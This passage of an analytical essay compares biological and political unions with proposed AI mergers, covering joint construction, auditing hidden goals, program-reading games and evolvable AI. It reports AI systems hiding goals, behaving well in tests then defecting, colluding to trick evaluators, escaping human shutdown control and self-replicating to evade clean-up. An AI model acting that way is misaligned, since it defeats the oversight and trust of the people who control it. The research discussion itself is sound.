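where f is the chance of finding an equally good replacement. Suppose each round brings a gain of 2, and help would raise the chance of another round from 80% to 90%. Helping is then worth up to 1 if the partner is irreplaceable, but only 0.5 if there is a 50% chance of finding a replacement.

If others can see the help, and both the partner and the possible replacement refuse to cooperate with anyone who fails to help, the same 50% chance instead raises the value of helping from 9 to 9.5. Partners who can easily leave each other may therefore help more in public and less in private.

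In experiments that Barclay cites, people were less willing to save a partner when a good alternative was available. They would pay to keep a cooperative partner in the game, but not particularly to increase that partner's earnings. A stake may give a party a reason to keep its partner available but not to make it richer, so adding s times the other's payoff can overstate how much shared fate achieves.

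A common threat can also create a shared stake that doesn't last. Guevara Beltran, Ayers and colleagues (2024), in *Shared fate was associated with sustained cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic*, cite a finding that volunteering in the United States doubled after the attacks of 11 September 2001 but returned to normal after two weeks. They also surveyed 1,006 people in several countries from March to August 2020 and found that people became less willing to cooperate, even though their sense of shared fate tended to grow. Willingness held up better among those with a strong sense of shared fate, but this is a correlation in self-reported data.

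A stake can stop preventing defection before it reaches zero. In the dilemma, a fall from 0.7 to 0.6 is enough to make defecting against a cooperator worthwhile.

People can misjudge their stakes too. *Measuring perceived fitness interdependence between humans and non-humans* notes that nobody can be certain how interdependent they are with someone else. Aktipis and colleagues warn that false signs of shared fate, such as manipulative talk of "brothers", may lead people to sacrifice themselves. Help that requires a sacrifice from the helper is better evidence than talk. In the model by Barclay and colleagues, helping someone to win their trust benefits only helpers who value that person enough to reciprocate the trust. They suggest that this is one reason the best hunters among the Martu, an Aboriginal people in Western Australia, give away so much of their meat.

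### How commitments fail

A check can give false alarms as well as miss planned defections. Suppose it has a 20% chance of wrongly flagging a player who intends to cooperate, and that player then gets 0 because the other defects. Cooperating is now worth an average of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so the check has to catch 65% of planned defections instead of 50%.

A check can also examine the wrong thing. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that have only partial information about each other. If both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other player sees, the partial information makes no difference, and both defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Testing has this weakness if a program can tell tests from real use, because it can then cooperate in every test and defect afterwards.

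Even a perfect check doesn't help if the terms omit a case, as can happen with the oil well and its pipeline.

Someone also has to enforce the terms. Tennenholtz assumes that the programs' choices are carried out, but in practice this may depend on a court, a parliament or an inspector with interests of its own, as Scotland's guarantees did after 1707.

Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021), in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, model an informant with a stake in both the person it informs and the person it describes. Their reasoning, applied to the dilemma, shows why even an impartial inspector might lie. Suppose the inspector knows that B will defect and that A will cooperate unless warned. If the inspector tells the truth, A and B get 1 each. If it lies, A gets 0 and B gets 5. An inspector with equal stakes in both prefers the lie, because the total is 5 instead of 2. It will tell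 the truth only if its stake in A is more than four times its stake in B. This assumes that A believes whatever the inspector says, and A might stop believing it after discovering a lie.

### Seven kinds of union

In biology, the nearest thing to an enforced commitment is a penalty that reliably follows defection.

| Union | Source of shared fate | Promises or penalties | Main foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
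| Organelle | Reproduces only with its host cell | Nuclear genes can block harmful organelle genes | Shared fate |
| Genome | Genes share a body and usually have an even chance of inheritance | Other genes can suppress cheats | Shared fate |
| Body | Cells begin as clones | Damaged cells die, and the immune system kills others | Shared fate |
| Mutualism, such as figs and wasps | Each species benefits from the other, but individual partners soon separate | Hosts starve or drop poor partners | Penalties |
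| Crown | Realms share a monarch and sometimes an enemy | The monarch promises to respect local laws | Commitment, often weakly enforced |
| Federation | Members may share a threat or a market | A constitution limits both the centre and the members | Commitment, often after a shared threat |
| Firm | Owners share the profits, but managers and workers have other interests | Courts enforce ownership and employment contracts | Commitment |

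Shared fate and checkable commitments aren't sharply distinct, because penalties, such as those that legumes impose on rhizobia, also tie one party's success to another's. According to *Principles of cooperation across systems*, Hamilton's rule applies whenever cooperators tend to interact with each other, even if they belong to different species.

Organelles, genomes and bodies are the most complete mergers, and all three rest mainly on shared fate. But this doesn't prove that a complete merger requires shared fate from the start. Parts that lose their independence come to share a fate as a result, so the merging may have caused the shared fate. All three are also biological, and their parts could not make promises.

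No party in any of the seven cases can confirm in advance what another will do. A fig tree can drop a fig only after a wasp has failed to pollinate it, and Scottish negotiators could read the treaty but couldn't know what later parliaments would do with it. Programs that read each other's code avoid this problem, at least in theory, because a program's code determines what it will do.

### Giving up the way out

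A party can make its promise to stay credible by destroying its alternatives. Nobody then has to enforce the promise, because staying has become the party's best option. Barclay lists several things that discourage switching partners, including legal contracts, living together and sharing secrets, and each increases a party's stake in its current partner. Scotland's parliament went further by voting to dissolve itself. A bacterium that loses the genes it needs to live outside its host also has to stay, although no promise was involved.

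If one party destroys its alternative to the union, its partner may take advantage of this. Suppose A and B produce 10 units together, could each get 4 alone, and split the gain from staying together equally. Each gets 5. If A destroys its alternative while B keeps its own, B gets its 4 plus half of the remaining 6, which makes 7. A gets 3, less than the 4 it could have had alone. If B destroys its alternative too, each gets 5 again.

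Aktipis and colleagues ask whether preventing partners from leaving rewards exploitation enough to undermine cooperation. In this example, losing its alternatives harms A only because B still has one. The parties can avoid the problem by giving up their alternatives at the same time, or by agreeing on binding terms before either does.

### Do the two foundations help each other?

A stake can make up for a weak check. With both in the dilemma, it pays to cooperate with a cooperator if

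q ≥ (2 − 3s) / (4 − s)

Without a stake, the check has to catch 50% of planned defections. A stake of 0.2 lowers this to about 37%.

But larger stakes can undermine the penalty. Suppose a player with a stake of 0.4 discovers that its partner is about to defect. If it defects in return, it gets 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. If it cooperates anyway, it gets 5 × 0.4 = 2. So it does better not to punish the partner, and a partner who knows this has no reason to fear the check. With stakes between 1/4 and 2/3, the penalty therefore has to be automatic, as it is with Tennenholtz's programs, which carry it out even if the player who submitted them would now prefer not to.

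Commitments can also change how much of a stake the parties have in each other. A contract that makes leaving harder increases that stake. Courts and inspections can reduce it, because they make it safer to deal with strangers and so make existing partners easier to replace. In Barclay's model, this reduces the help that partners give each other when nobody is watching, which inspections can't enforce.

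## Where does the comparison fail for AI agents that can inspect each other?

Scotland's negotiators had to trust a parliament that did not exist yet. AI agents might not need that kind of trust if they could watch their successor being built and check its goal before handing anything over. That would remove several of the problems that broke up older unions, but it depends on how well one agent can identify another's goals.

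### Joint construction

Dai credits Tim Freeman, who wrote on the same mailing list, with the basic method for one agent to prove to another which program it runs. Agent A could show agent B one program while running another, so B can't rely on what A shows it. In Freeman's method, both agents monitor the construction of a new machine and see which program goes into it. A then gives the machine everything it owns and shuts down, so B knows which program now controls those resources.

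Dai turned this proof into a merger by having B shut down too. Both agents hand their resources to the same machine, which runs a program they have agreed on. He called this "secure joint construction" and conjectured that it allows the same agreements as letting programs read each other's code. In a simple model, the two methods support the same outcomes if the joint machine can make random choices.

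Once A has handed over its resources, B might keep its own. Dai's solution is to program the machine to carry out the agreement only if both parties transfer their resources. If only one does, the machine acts exactly as that party would have acted alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each party 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, the machine would defect against a party that held back. That party would get at most 1, so it does better to transfer.

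Joint construction helps the parties enforce an agreement but not reach one. Dai thinks enforcement is usually the bigger problem. In his example, countries A and B both know that A has a 0.9 probability of winning a war, and that the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead, with A winning on nine of the sides. But A could attack anyway if it lost the roll. This would raise B's overall chance of being conquered to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so B has little reason to agree to the roll. Two AIs could instead give their resources to a machine that rolls the die and then adopts the winner's goal, which would leave the loser with nothing to fight with.

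### What it would remove

If joint construction worked perfectly, it would remove four common sources of trouble:

| Source of trouble | Example from an older union | After joint construction |
|---|---|---|
| Heirs | Britain and Hanover separated when their crowns passed to different people | The successor doesn't have to die, so nobody needs to inherit |
| Parts with their own interests | A carmaker's brake division wants to keep its profits | The successor has one goal, and the original agents are gone |
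| A way out | Norway's parliament declared independence and kept governing | Neither party has resources or institutions of its own |
| Repeated enforcement | Worker honeybees have to keep destroying each other's eggs | The parties check the successor once, before it takes over |

All of this assumes that the original agents disappear. A program can copy itself to computers that the other party doesn't know about. A hidden copy of A could later try to recover A's old resources, much as the Duke of Braganza claimed the Portuguese throne after Spanish kings had held it for sixty years. The copy would start with almost nothing, so it might not be very dangerous. But B can't rule out a hidden copy by inspecting the new machine, because the copy would be somewhere else.

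An agent may also not be free to merge. Dai points out that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it would have trouble merging with one that doesn't. If people kept that power over the successor, they could later change the goal the other AI had agreed to, but if they gave it up, they would lose control of their own AI.

Dai also acknowledged that he was assuming the necessary technology would exist. Even if it did, it might be too expensive or slow for agents that are very far apart.

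### Goals that nobody can read

The parties can watch the successor being built, so they know which program it runs. This is enough if the program's goal is written explicitly in its code. But today's most capable AI systems are neural networks, which consist of billions of numbers adjusted by training, and the system's goal isn't written in any of them. B could check every number in A's network and still not know what A would do with B's resources. Ngo therefore argues that joint construction solves the problem only for agents with explicit utility functions, since without them the parties have nothing to average.

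In reply to a similar objection, Dai said that AIs may not need to write down their utility functions. They could find the part of each network that encodes its goals, then build a successor that maximises a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. They would probably still have to understand those parts to agree on the weights, since the two outputs have no common scale.

A network's goals may also be inseparable from the rest of it. In that case, Dai expects AIs with separable goals to outcompete other AIs, because they could merge and so coordinate better. This assumes that they would be nearly as capable as the others. Ngo's first reaction was to doubt this, and he compared explicit utility functions to older AI systems built from symbols and rules, which couldn't compete with neural networks.

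Two AIs could also train a successor whose values are a compromise between their own, without using utility functions. But they couldn't work out the successor's goals from its design, so they would have to test it and judge from its behaviour.

Even short programs can be hard to predict when their code is fully visible. Duclaux and colleagues give an example in which one program cooperates only if it can find a proof, below a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate. The opponent cooperates with everyone except one particular program, and it checks for that program by searching for a proof of identity under the same length limit. Against the first program this search fails, so the opponent cooperates. But the first program can't prove that the opponent will cooperate without proving that the search will fail, and that proof may exceed the limit. If it does, the first program defects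 against a partner that would have cooperated. Whether the proof fits is tied to an unsolved problem in mathematics.

### Changing goals to get better terms

An agent can also gain by misrepresenting its goals. Ngo imagines an agent that demands extra cake, claiming that it gets very angry without it. Joint construction should expose this lie. But the agent might benefit from rewriting itself so that it really does get angry. It could then honestly prove its new goal and get the extra cake.

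Suppose A and B can share ten cakes if they agree, but would get only two each otherwise. If they split the gain equally, each gets five. Now A rewrites itself to prefer no deal to getting fewer than seven cakes. A needs seven and B needs two, which leaves one cake to split equally, so A gets 7.5 and B gets 2.5. But if B rewrites itself in the same way, they need 14 cakes between them, so there is no deal and each gets two.

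Dai responds that the parties should agree on a way to find out each agent's real goals, perhaps from records of its training, and base the merger on those rather than on the goals the agent reports or even the ones it currently has. He thinks a superintelligent AI could probably make a good guess at another agent's real goals from simulations and its knowledge of that agent's history.

Ngo doubts this. An agent may be able to read the goals of a much less capable one, but two equally capable agents can put as much intelligence into hiding their own goals as into detecting each other's. Old records may not settle the matter either, because an AI that once showed a worrying goal and no longer does may have changed or may have become better at hiding it. Ngo adds that if agents could reliably infer each other's goals, they wouldn't need joint construction to reveal them.

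Dai then suggested that AIs might develop a way to open their internals to each other, on condition that the other does the same. He compared this to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly left some of each other's spies alone. If a flock of geese set off a radar warning, a spy could report that no attack was under way. Both AIs would gain from such openness, so they would plausibly agree to it. But it works only if an agent can't fake what it reveals and the other agent can understand it.

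### Two parties and no referee

Dai's stated aim was to do without courts, and when he first proposed mergers, he asked who would serve as the trusted third party once only two groups of self-modifying minds were left. Joint construction partly answers his question, because the two parties can check the new machine themselves.

The parties still need equipment they both trust. If A made the chips or the measuring instruments, it could have tampered with them. B can bring its own instruments, but then A has to check those.

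ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, describes two technologies that might help. Programmable cryptography lets computers work with data that stays encrypted, so two agents might be able to compute a result together without revealing everything they know. ARIA considers it "not practical yet for many applications", although it is improving quickly. The second technology is secure hardware with a hidden key, which can be used to prove that the hardware is genuine (called attestation). But the manufacturer could keep a copy of the key, so both agents would have to trust the manufacturer as a third party.

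Timing can also help show where a program runs. Alice writes a program that takes ten seconds to unpack itself if it runs directly on a certain kind of chip, and gives it to Carol. If the program's answer arrives late, Carol may be running it inside a simulation she controls. This method needs no secret key, but Alice has to know exactly how fast Carol's hardware is. Like attestation, it doesn't reveal what the program's goals are.

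### Why simple goals are easier to merge

Ngo thinks mergers depend less on whether the parties maximise a utility function than on whether their goals are legible, meaning simple enough for others to see and understand. A neural network might maximise a utility function that nobody can read. His examples of easier mergers are companies and the marriage that joined Spain, because shareholder value and the interests of two royal families were simple enough to combine.

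He adds a hypothetical example in which a small council decides what happens with advanced AI. A dictator could easily join in exchange for a seat, but a democracy would find it harder because many of its citizens wouldn't want to give their current leader so much power.

The Spanish case supports only part of Ngo's argument. The marriage was a simple deal between two families, but Aragon kept its own parliaments for more than two centuries. Similarly, the goal of shareholder value allowed Daimler and Chrysler to merge but didn't make their managers want the same things. A merger can be easy to agree on when the leaders' goal is easy to see, even if the people below them have other aims. AI agents would avoid this problem only if all of each agent's parts shared the goal that the other agent could see.

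If simple goals make mergers easier, agents with complicated goals may face pressure to simplify them. Dai worries that people, or AIs that share human values, might do this to join a powerful coalition, or to defend themselves against one, before they understand what they really want. Ngo is more optimistic. He thinks the universe has enough resources for many deals that benefit everyone. He also thinks few agents would want simpler goals, which gives agents a reason to agree not to compete by simplifying them.

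### One maximiser or separate powers?

Ngo also objects to the weighted average itself. If Alice and Bob each value every additional cake as much as the last, their merged agent gives all the cakes to whichever of them has more weight, much as the successor of the paperclip and thumbtack AIs might make only paperclips. With equal weights, the merged agent is indifferent to who gets the cakes, so a tiny difference in cost could decide who gets all of them. A coin toss would be fair, but the loser would have a strong reason to break the agreement.

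Part of the problem disappears if each additional cake is worth less than the last. Suppose the value of x cakes is √x, and Alice's goal has weight w. To maximise the weighted sum, the merged agent divides the cakes in the ratio

w² : (1 − w)²

With ten cakes and equal weights, Alice and Bob get five each. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, Alice gets about 6.9 and Bob 3.1, so a small change in the weights no longer completely changes the split.

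Critics of Ngo's argument point out that two AIs would want an efficient merger, one that can't be made better for either without making it worse for the other. If they share the same beliefs, every efficient merger maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, with a coin toss in cases like the cakes. Agents with realistic goals would probably value additional resources less the more they had, so they would seldom need a coin toss.

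Ngo's reply is about trust. He compares a merger to a marriage in which each spouse makes some of the decisions. The marriage isn't fully efficient, because their choices may not fit together. It could be fully efficient if one spouse decided everything and gave the other's wishes their proper weight. But the other spouse would refuse, because nothing would make a spouse with all the power keep caring about the other's wishes. Countries accept some inefficiency from democratic competition for the same reason.

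Suppose a faithful merged agent would be worth 5 to each party, separate powers would be worth 4, and a merged agent that secretly served only A would be worth 0 to B. B should agree to the merger only if it is more than 80% sure that the agent is faithful. If separate powers were worth only 3, that threshold would fall to 60%.

Joint construction is meant to provide this confidence. If the parties can build a successor and verify its goals, the argument for the weighted sum applies. Ngo is considering parties that can't do this and have to form a joint agent out of the agents they already are, so both sides can be right.

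For these parties, Ngo proposes "coalitional agency", in which the members keep their own goals and agree on a procedure for making decisions, preferably one in which each does best by taking part honestly. In a familiar example, one person cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. A larger coalition might use prediction markets to settle disputes about facts, auctions to choose plans, and votes to choose values. In one such vote, each member's favourite option wins with a probability equal to that member's share of the votes. A procedure can also handle cases that nobody foresaw.

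Ngo describes these ideas as vague and tentative. Such a coalition would resemble a federation more than Dai's single successor, because its members would still have their own interests and might be able to leave.

### How well can anyone check an AI's goals?

Researchers have begun to measure how well auditors can discover an AI system's hidden behaviours. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a geopolitical power. Some models learned their behaviour from sample conversations, others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to admit their behaviour.

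An AI investigator questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58% of the time with the best additional tool, which used another AI to write many different texts for the model to continue.

Tools for inspecting the network's internals did worse. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they made almost no difference on models that had learned from sample conversations. One tool, which altered the network's internal activity to make the model more honest, reduced overall success to 22.3%. These results count against the idea that AIs will trust each other because they can read each other's internals.

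We can apply these success rates to the example in which B needs to be 80% sure that the successor is faithful. Suppose B starts out 70% sure, and an audit that never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the audit catches 35.5% of unfaithful successors, B becomes about 78% sure and still refuses. If it catches 58%, B becomes about 85% sure and agrees. So an imperfect audit can make a merger possible, but only if B was fairly confident to begin with.

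This calculation may overstate how well the auditors would do. Every model in the experiment had something to hide, so the results don't show how often an investigator would wrongly accuse a model that had nothing to hide. The best tool's advantage also largely disappeared on models that were trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing. An advanced AI might hide its goals even better.

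In other ways the results may be too pessimistic. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it overlooked or misunderstood useful evidence that some tools uncovered. It also couldn't see how the models had been trained, whereas parties to a joint construction could watch the whole process.

### Language models that read each other's code

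Language models do much better at reading short programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and still right 84.2% of the time when the researchers had replaced almost every meaningful name in the code.

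A check this accurate could sustain cooperation. Suppose it makes each kind of error 12% of the time in the single-round dilemma. On average, a player who plans to cooperate with a cooperator then gets 0.88 × 3 = 2.64, while one who plans to defect gets 0.12 × 5 + 0.88 × 1 = 1.48. But nobody had written these 239 programs to deceive a reader, and the models made more mistakes with programs that acted partly at random.

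In a second experiment, copies of the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. After each of ten games, they could read the opponent's last program and write a new one. Some were told to maximise their score without deceiving anyone, some to use deception where it helped, and the rest only to maximise their score. The deceptive players wrote more programs designed to mislead, but they didn't score much better than their opponents.

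The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first game and much less afterwards, as the players increasingly responded to what had happened in earlier games. Reading code may therefore matter most between strangers, which would make it more useful for a merger, which happens only once.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations in which the more successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, either a population of honest players or a population of deceptive ones could be stable. In a coin-collecting game, the plain score-maximisers replaced both. Visible code therefore didn't guarantee that honest players would win.

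Duclaux and colleagues varied how much eight simple programs could learn about each other. Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that it faced a suitable opponent. More information led to more cooperation, except in some narrow ranges where the programs knew very little. The researchers see this partly as a danger, because AIs whose job is to check each other might work together against the people who rely on them. Developers may therefore have a reason to stop AI agents from inspecting each other.

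In both studies, the visible program is separate from whoever wrote it. Kimi K2's opponents could read its code, but not its instructions to be honest or deceptive. Two AIs could still use a short, readable program for a simple task, such as dividing a fixed stock of resources. A successor that had to run everything they owned would probably need to be about as complex as they were, and so about as hard to read.

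### Could a merged agent come apart?

Even if two agents build a successor with the right goal, it might run as thousands of copies in different places. Dai allowed for this and assumed that the AIs would solve the practical problems, such as how copies recognise each other and agree on what to do.

Copies of a program can stay more alike than the cells of a body, because a computer can compare two files exactly and correct any errors. But copies that learn from experience have to change, and the risk that at least one drifts away from the shared goal grows with the number of copies, as the risk of cancer grows with the number of cells. If each of 10,000 copies has a one in 10,000 chance of drifting in a year, and they drift independently, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. If the copies share a flaw, they may all drift in the same direction, leaving no unaffected copy to detect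 the change.

The merged agent could regularly delete its copies and restart them from one checked original, much as each generation of animals starts from a single cell. This would remove most of the drift, but also whatever the copies had learned. To keep what they learned, the agent would have to change the original, and somebody would have to repeat Dai's single inspection after each change.

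A goal can also stop making sense as an agent learns more. An earlier essay by Ngo, *Coalitional agency*, gives the example of a medieval believer whose highest goal is to get into heaven. If he becomes convinced there is no heaven, he has to drop the goal or find a substitute, such as avoiding suffering in this life. A merged agent might face the same choice about a goal that the original agents had agreed on. They might have wanted different substitutes, but they would no longer exist to negotiate.

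*Coalitional agency* also asks what would make a later version of an agent keep its earlier promises. The later version may be tempted to break them if the earlier one was badly mistaken and the promises turn out to be burdensome. The earlier version may also be too unsophisticated to predict what the later one will do. One reason to keep the promises is that an agent that breaks its predecessor's commitments can hardly expect its successors to respect its own. The essay treats this only as a possibility that needs more research.

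A merged agent with specialised parts might develop a version of what the economist Robin Hanson calls organisational rot, in which the divisions of an organisation become so entangled that it works less and less well. Clear boundaries between the parts' responsibilities or occasional reorganisation might prevent this. But if the reorganisation comes from the top, the parts may not trust it to respect their interests. This would be less of a problem if the parts all shared one goal.

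There is little evidence yet about whether copies of an AI would drift apart in practice. Duclaux and colleagues mention reports of the opposite problem in a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had no merger agreement, but they reportedly worked together to trick the system evaluating them, and some gave up their own chances by ending their runs to get information for others.

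## Could selection, rather than agreement, join AI systems into larger individuals?

Dai's AIs merge because each expects merging to serve its own goals. Selection can join organisms without any such expectation. The mitochondrion was once a free-living bacterium, and it became one organism with its host because, over many generations, cells whose parts worked well together left more descendants.

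The claim that AI agents will choose to merge is separate from the claim that selection could turn AI systems that depend on each other, or on people, into a single unit without anyone deciding that it should. Merging by choice requires only one agreement between parties that can bargain, while selection requires no bargaining but does require a population and many rounds of copying.

### What selection needs

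Natural selection can act on anything that multiplies, provided that copies resemble their originals but vary, and that some of the variation affects how many further copies are made. Before a group can evolve as an individual, these conditions must hold for groups themselves. Groups must produce new groups that resemble them, and some of the differences between groups must affect how many new groups each produces.

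Selection among groups requires groups that reproduce, but reproduction is complicated and looks like something that only selection among groups could have produced. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, answers that the surroundings can provide it at first, which he calls ecological scaffolding. He imagines a pond where bacteria find enough oxygen only at the surface and can stay there only by clinging to reeds. A single cell settles on each reed, and its descendants form a mat. When a mat grows too heavy and sinks, a cell from another mat settles on the empty reed. Mats therefore have offspring that resemble them, although the cells have evolved no ability to form groups. Mats whose cells multiply too fast sink early and leave fewer successors, so selection among mats starts to change the cells.

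Rainey also reports an experiment in which Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell filled 60 small wells with two strains of one bacterium. The strains differed only in whether they glowed red or green, so an equal mix looked yellow. Every 48 hours, they discarded half of the communities and started two new ones from each of the rest, each with about 100 cells. When they kept communities at random, the green strain, which grew faster, had taken over every community after 35 rounds. Even a 10% advantage per round would multiply the ratio of green to red cells by 28 in that time. When they kept the yellowest communities instead, both strains survived.

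At that stage only the researchers were holding the strains together. Rainey expects that the strains would eventually hold themselves together. Suppose one in ten new communities closely resembles its parent. A community with two offspring then leaves an average of 0.2 that closely resemble it. If a mutation changes how red cells interact with green ones and raises the proportion to half, its community leaves an average of one, five times as many, and communities with the mutation soon replace the others.

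### Programs that evolve

Selection works on software too. Around 1990 the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a virtual world in which small programs copied themselves, with occasional errors, and competed for memory and processor time. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that the only selective pressure was for fast copying, so the programs became shorter. Some began to run other programs' copying code. According to *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, these parasites could no longer reproduce without a host. Parasites of the parasites followed, then forms of immunity, and eventually programs that cooperated.

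None of this amounts to a merger. A parasite in Tierra needs a host, but any suitable host will do, and each program still leaves its own copies. So programs can evolve dependence and cooperation while remaining separate, as figs and their wasps have.

Partnerships become closer in models where the partners have to reproduce as a group. Rainey cites simulations of communities like the red and green ones, in which the strength of the interactions between two types could evolve. The interactions evolved to correct random changes in the ratio of the two types, so new communities resembled their parents more reliably. This suggests that what Tierra lacked was a way for whole groups to reproduce, though the models are simple and the modellers imposed the group reproduction.

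### People as the mitochondria

In September 2025, Rainey and Michael Hochberg of the University of Montpellier applied this reasoning to people and AI in an opinion article in *PNAS*, using the complex cell as their model. According to a summary by the Santa Fe Institute, where Hochberg is an external professor, they argue that people shape AI and AI increasingly shapes what people think and do, until AI becomes "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual". People might then be parts of something that AI coordinates.

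In a blog post that shares the article's title, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Bownds (2025) points out that this would involve competition. Cultures already compete, and as each adopts AI in its own way, the competitors could become combinations of a culture and its AI. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes the idea as still speculative.

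For selection to join humans and AI into larger individuals, the combination has to reproduce, so growing dependence on AI would not be enough. In a 2023 article, Rainey suggested how this could happen. Society could require people to carry AI devices, and each child could receive a device with algorithms copied from those of its parents. Children would then inherit a pairing of genes and AI, and pairings that led to more children would become more common. Rainey worried that somebody might deliberately set up such a system for bad ends.

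People made AI, whereas the host cell did not make the ancestor of mitochondria. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, asks whether something that a lineage produces can later join it in a new individual. Most such products don't. Duplicated genes, tools and language, for example, have changed how their makers evolve without creating a new individual. Transmissible cancers show that an animal's own cells can live on as separate parasites, but not that they can then join the animal in a new individual. For that step, he cites experiments on bacteria, in which mutant cells that exploited a group also helped to found new groups, much as eggs and sperm found new bodies. The mutants were close relatives of the cells they exploited, so the result may not apply to people and machines.

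Rainey considers three ways in which AI and human evolution could become linked:

| What happens to the AI | Does the human–AI pair reproduce? |
|---|---|
| It persists, and developers keep retraining it | No |
| It copies itself, evolves and becomes tied to people | Possibly |
| Children inherit it from their parents | Yes, if the inheritance is reliable |

He counts today's language models among the systems that only persist. They accumulate improvements through retraining, but they have no offspring of their own.

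Slow selection is a problem for any version that relies on human children. The bacteria went through 35 rounds of selection in 70 days, whereas 35 human generations take nearly a thousand years. AI companies replace their models every year or so, and people switch between them freely, so no line of AI stays with a family long enough for them to adapt to each other.

Companies could change much faster. As Rainey points out, they vary and compete but don't normally reproduce. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in an AI system, someone could copy that system elsewhere and hire new people to work with it. The new company would resemble the old one, and the market would select among such copies. People would probably keep their jobs to the extent that they followed the AI's routines. Fast-food chains already copy their routines into new outlets, but one company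 owns the brand and can change the rules for all of them. Schönfeldt discusses the same idea in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, and notes that it is still unclear how people and replicating AI lineages would come under this kind of selection.

Even if people started such a transition, they would not necessarily end up in charge. As complex cells evolved, the nucleus took control and the mitochondrion lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up in a position like the mitochondrion's. The Max Planck Society stresses that he is setting out conditions for recognising such a transition, not predicting one.

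### Domesticated or feral?

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry (who co-wrote the 1995 book on major transitions) and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a more urgent warning in *PNAS*. They think that AI capable of Darwinian evolution, which they call "evolvable AI", may soon emerge. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* reproduces their distinction between two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria for success and control which systems reproduce. In an "ecosystem" scenario, nobody does, and whatever spreads best in an open environment becomes more common.

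Breeding has made farm animals easier to control, but the three researchers don't expect selection to do the same for AI. Farmers selected for traits such as the taste of milk, which don't help a cow escape, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might well help an AI do so. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* adds that high intelligence isn't even necessary, since the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects.

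They also argue that imperfect control breeds resistance, as antibiotics do. Suppose a program has a million ordinary copies and one variant that hides better. In each round, a clean-up deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the variants, and every survivor then turns into ten. After six rounds, one ordinary copy and more than 15,000 variants would remain on average. Müller and his co-authors conclude that human control over AI reproduction has to be complete.

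Szathmáry fears a major transition in which evolvable AI would replace people or at least dominate them. That would produce a new kind of evolving population, but not a union, because nothing would have merged. The warning is only indirectly relevant to mergers: selection can't join AI systems into larger individuals unless they first have something like lineages, which evolvable AI would have.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in *PNAS* in July 2026 that AI is domesticated, not feral. He had already made the argument at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* Müller and his colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that uses a language model to rewrite coding agents and then tests the new versions, as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry objects that this is breeding, because people chose the coding tests that determine which agents have successors. He adds that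 chess computers have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control.

The chess example is weak because skill at chess does not help an AI system escape a computer, while skill at writing code and finding security flaws could. Boudry has a better answer to the objection that many users now copy and modify openly available models. Medieval farmers and dog owners had no central breeding programme either, and their animals still became tame. Because breeders wanted different things, dogs were less likely to all evolve in one dangerous direction.

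In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding itself can go wrong, because developers of complex AI can judge only its behaviour, and tests may miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in a million uses, 100,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing it, yet a billion uses would produce about a thousand such failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They concede that evolution didn't produce these abilities, but the abilities would make uncontrolled evolution possible.

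In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders also judged only what they could see, since they knew nothing about genes. But misjudging a model can have wider effects than misjudging one puppy, because a company may run millions of copies of the model.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Simon Friederich had already accepted that superintelligent AIs reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI. If some escaped anyway, he expects a long arms race, as with computer viruses, and not the end of humanity. The two sides differ mainly over how close uncontrolled evolution is and how bad it would be. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeding and ecosystems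 until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds.

### Which conditions do today's systems meet?

| Condition | Current AI systems |
|---|---|
| Copying | Yes, although people do almost all of it |
| Heritable variation | Yes, when developers adapt an existing model and its successor keeps most of what it learned |
| Differences in success | Yes, although people mostly choose which versions to keep |
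| Reproduction as a group | Rarely |

The first three conditions are enough for breeding, so Boudry's description fits most of what happens now. The experiments with self-copying show that people could lose control of the first condition.

The last condition matters most for a union, though. Two AI agents that work together usually run on models that also do thousands of unrelated jobs. A developer can copy one agent without the other, and neither depends on that particular partner.

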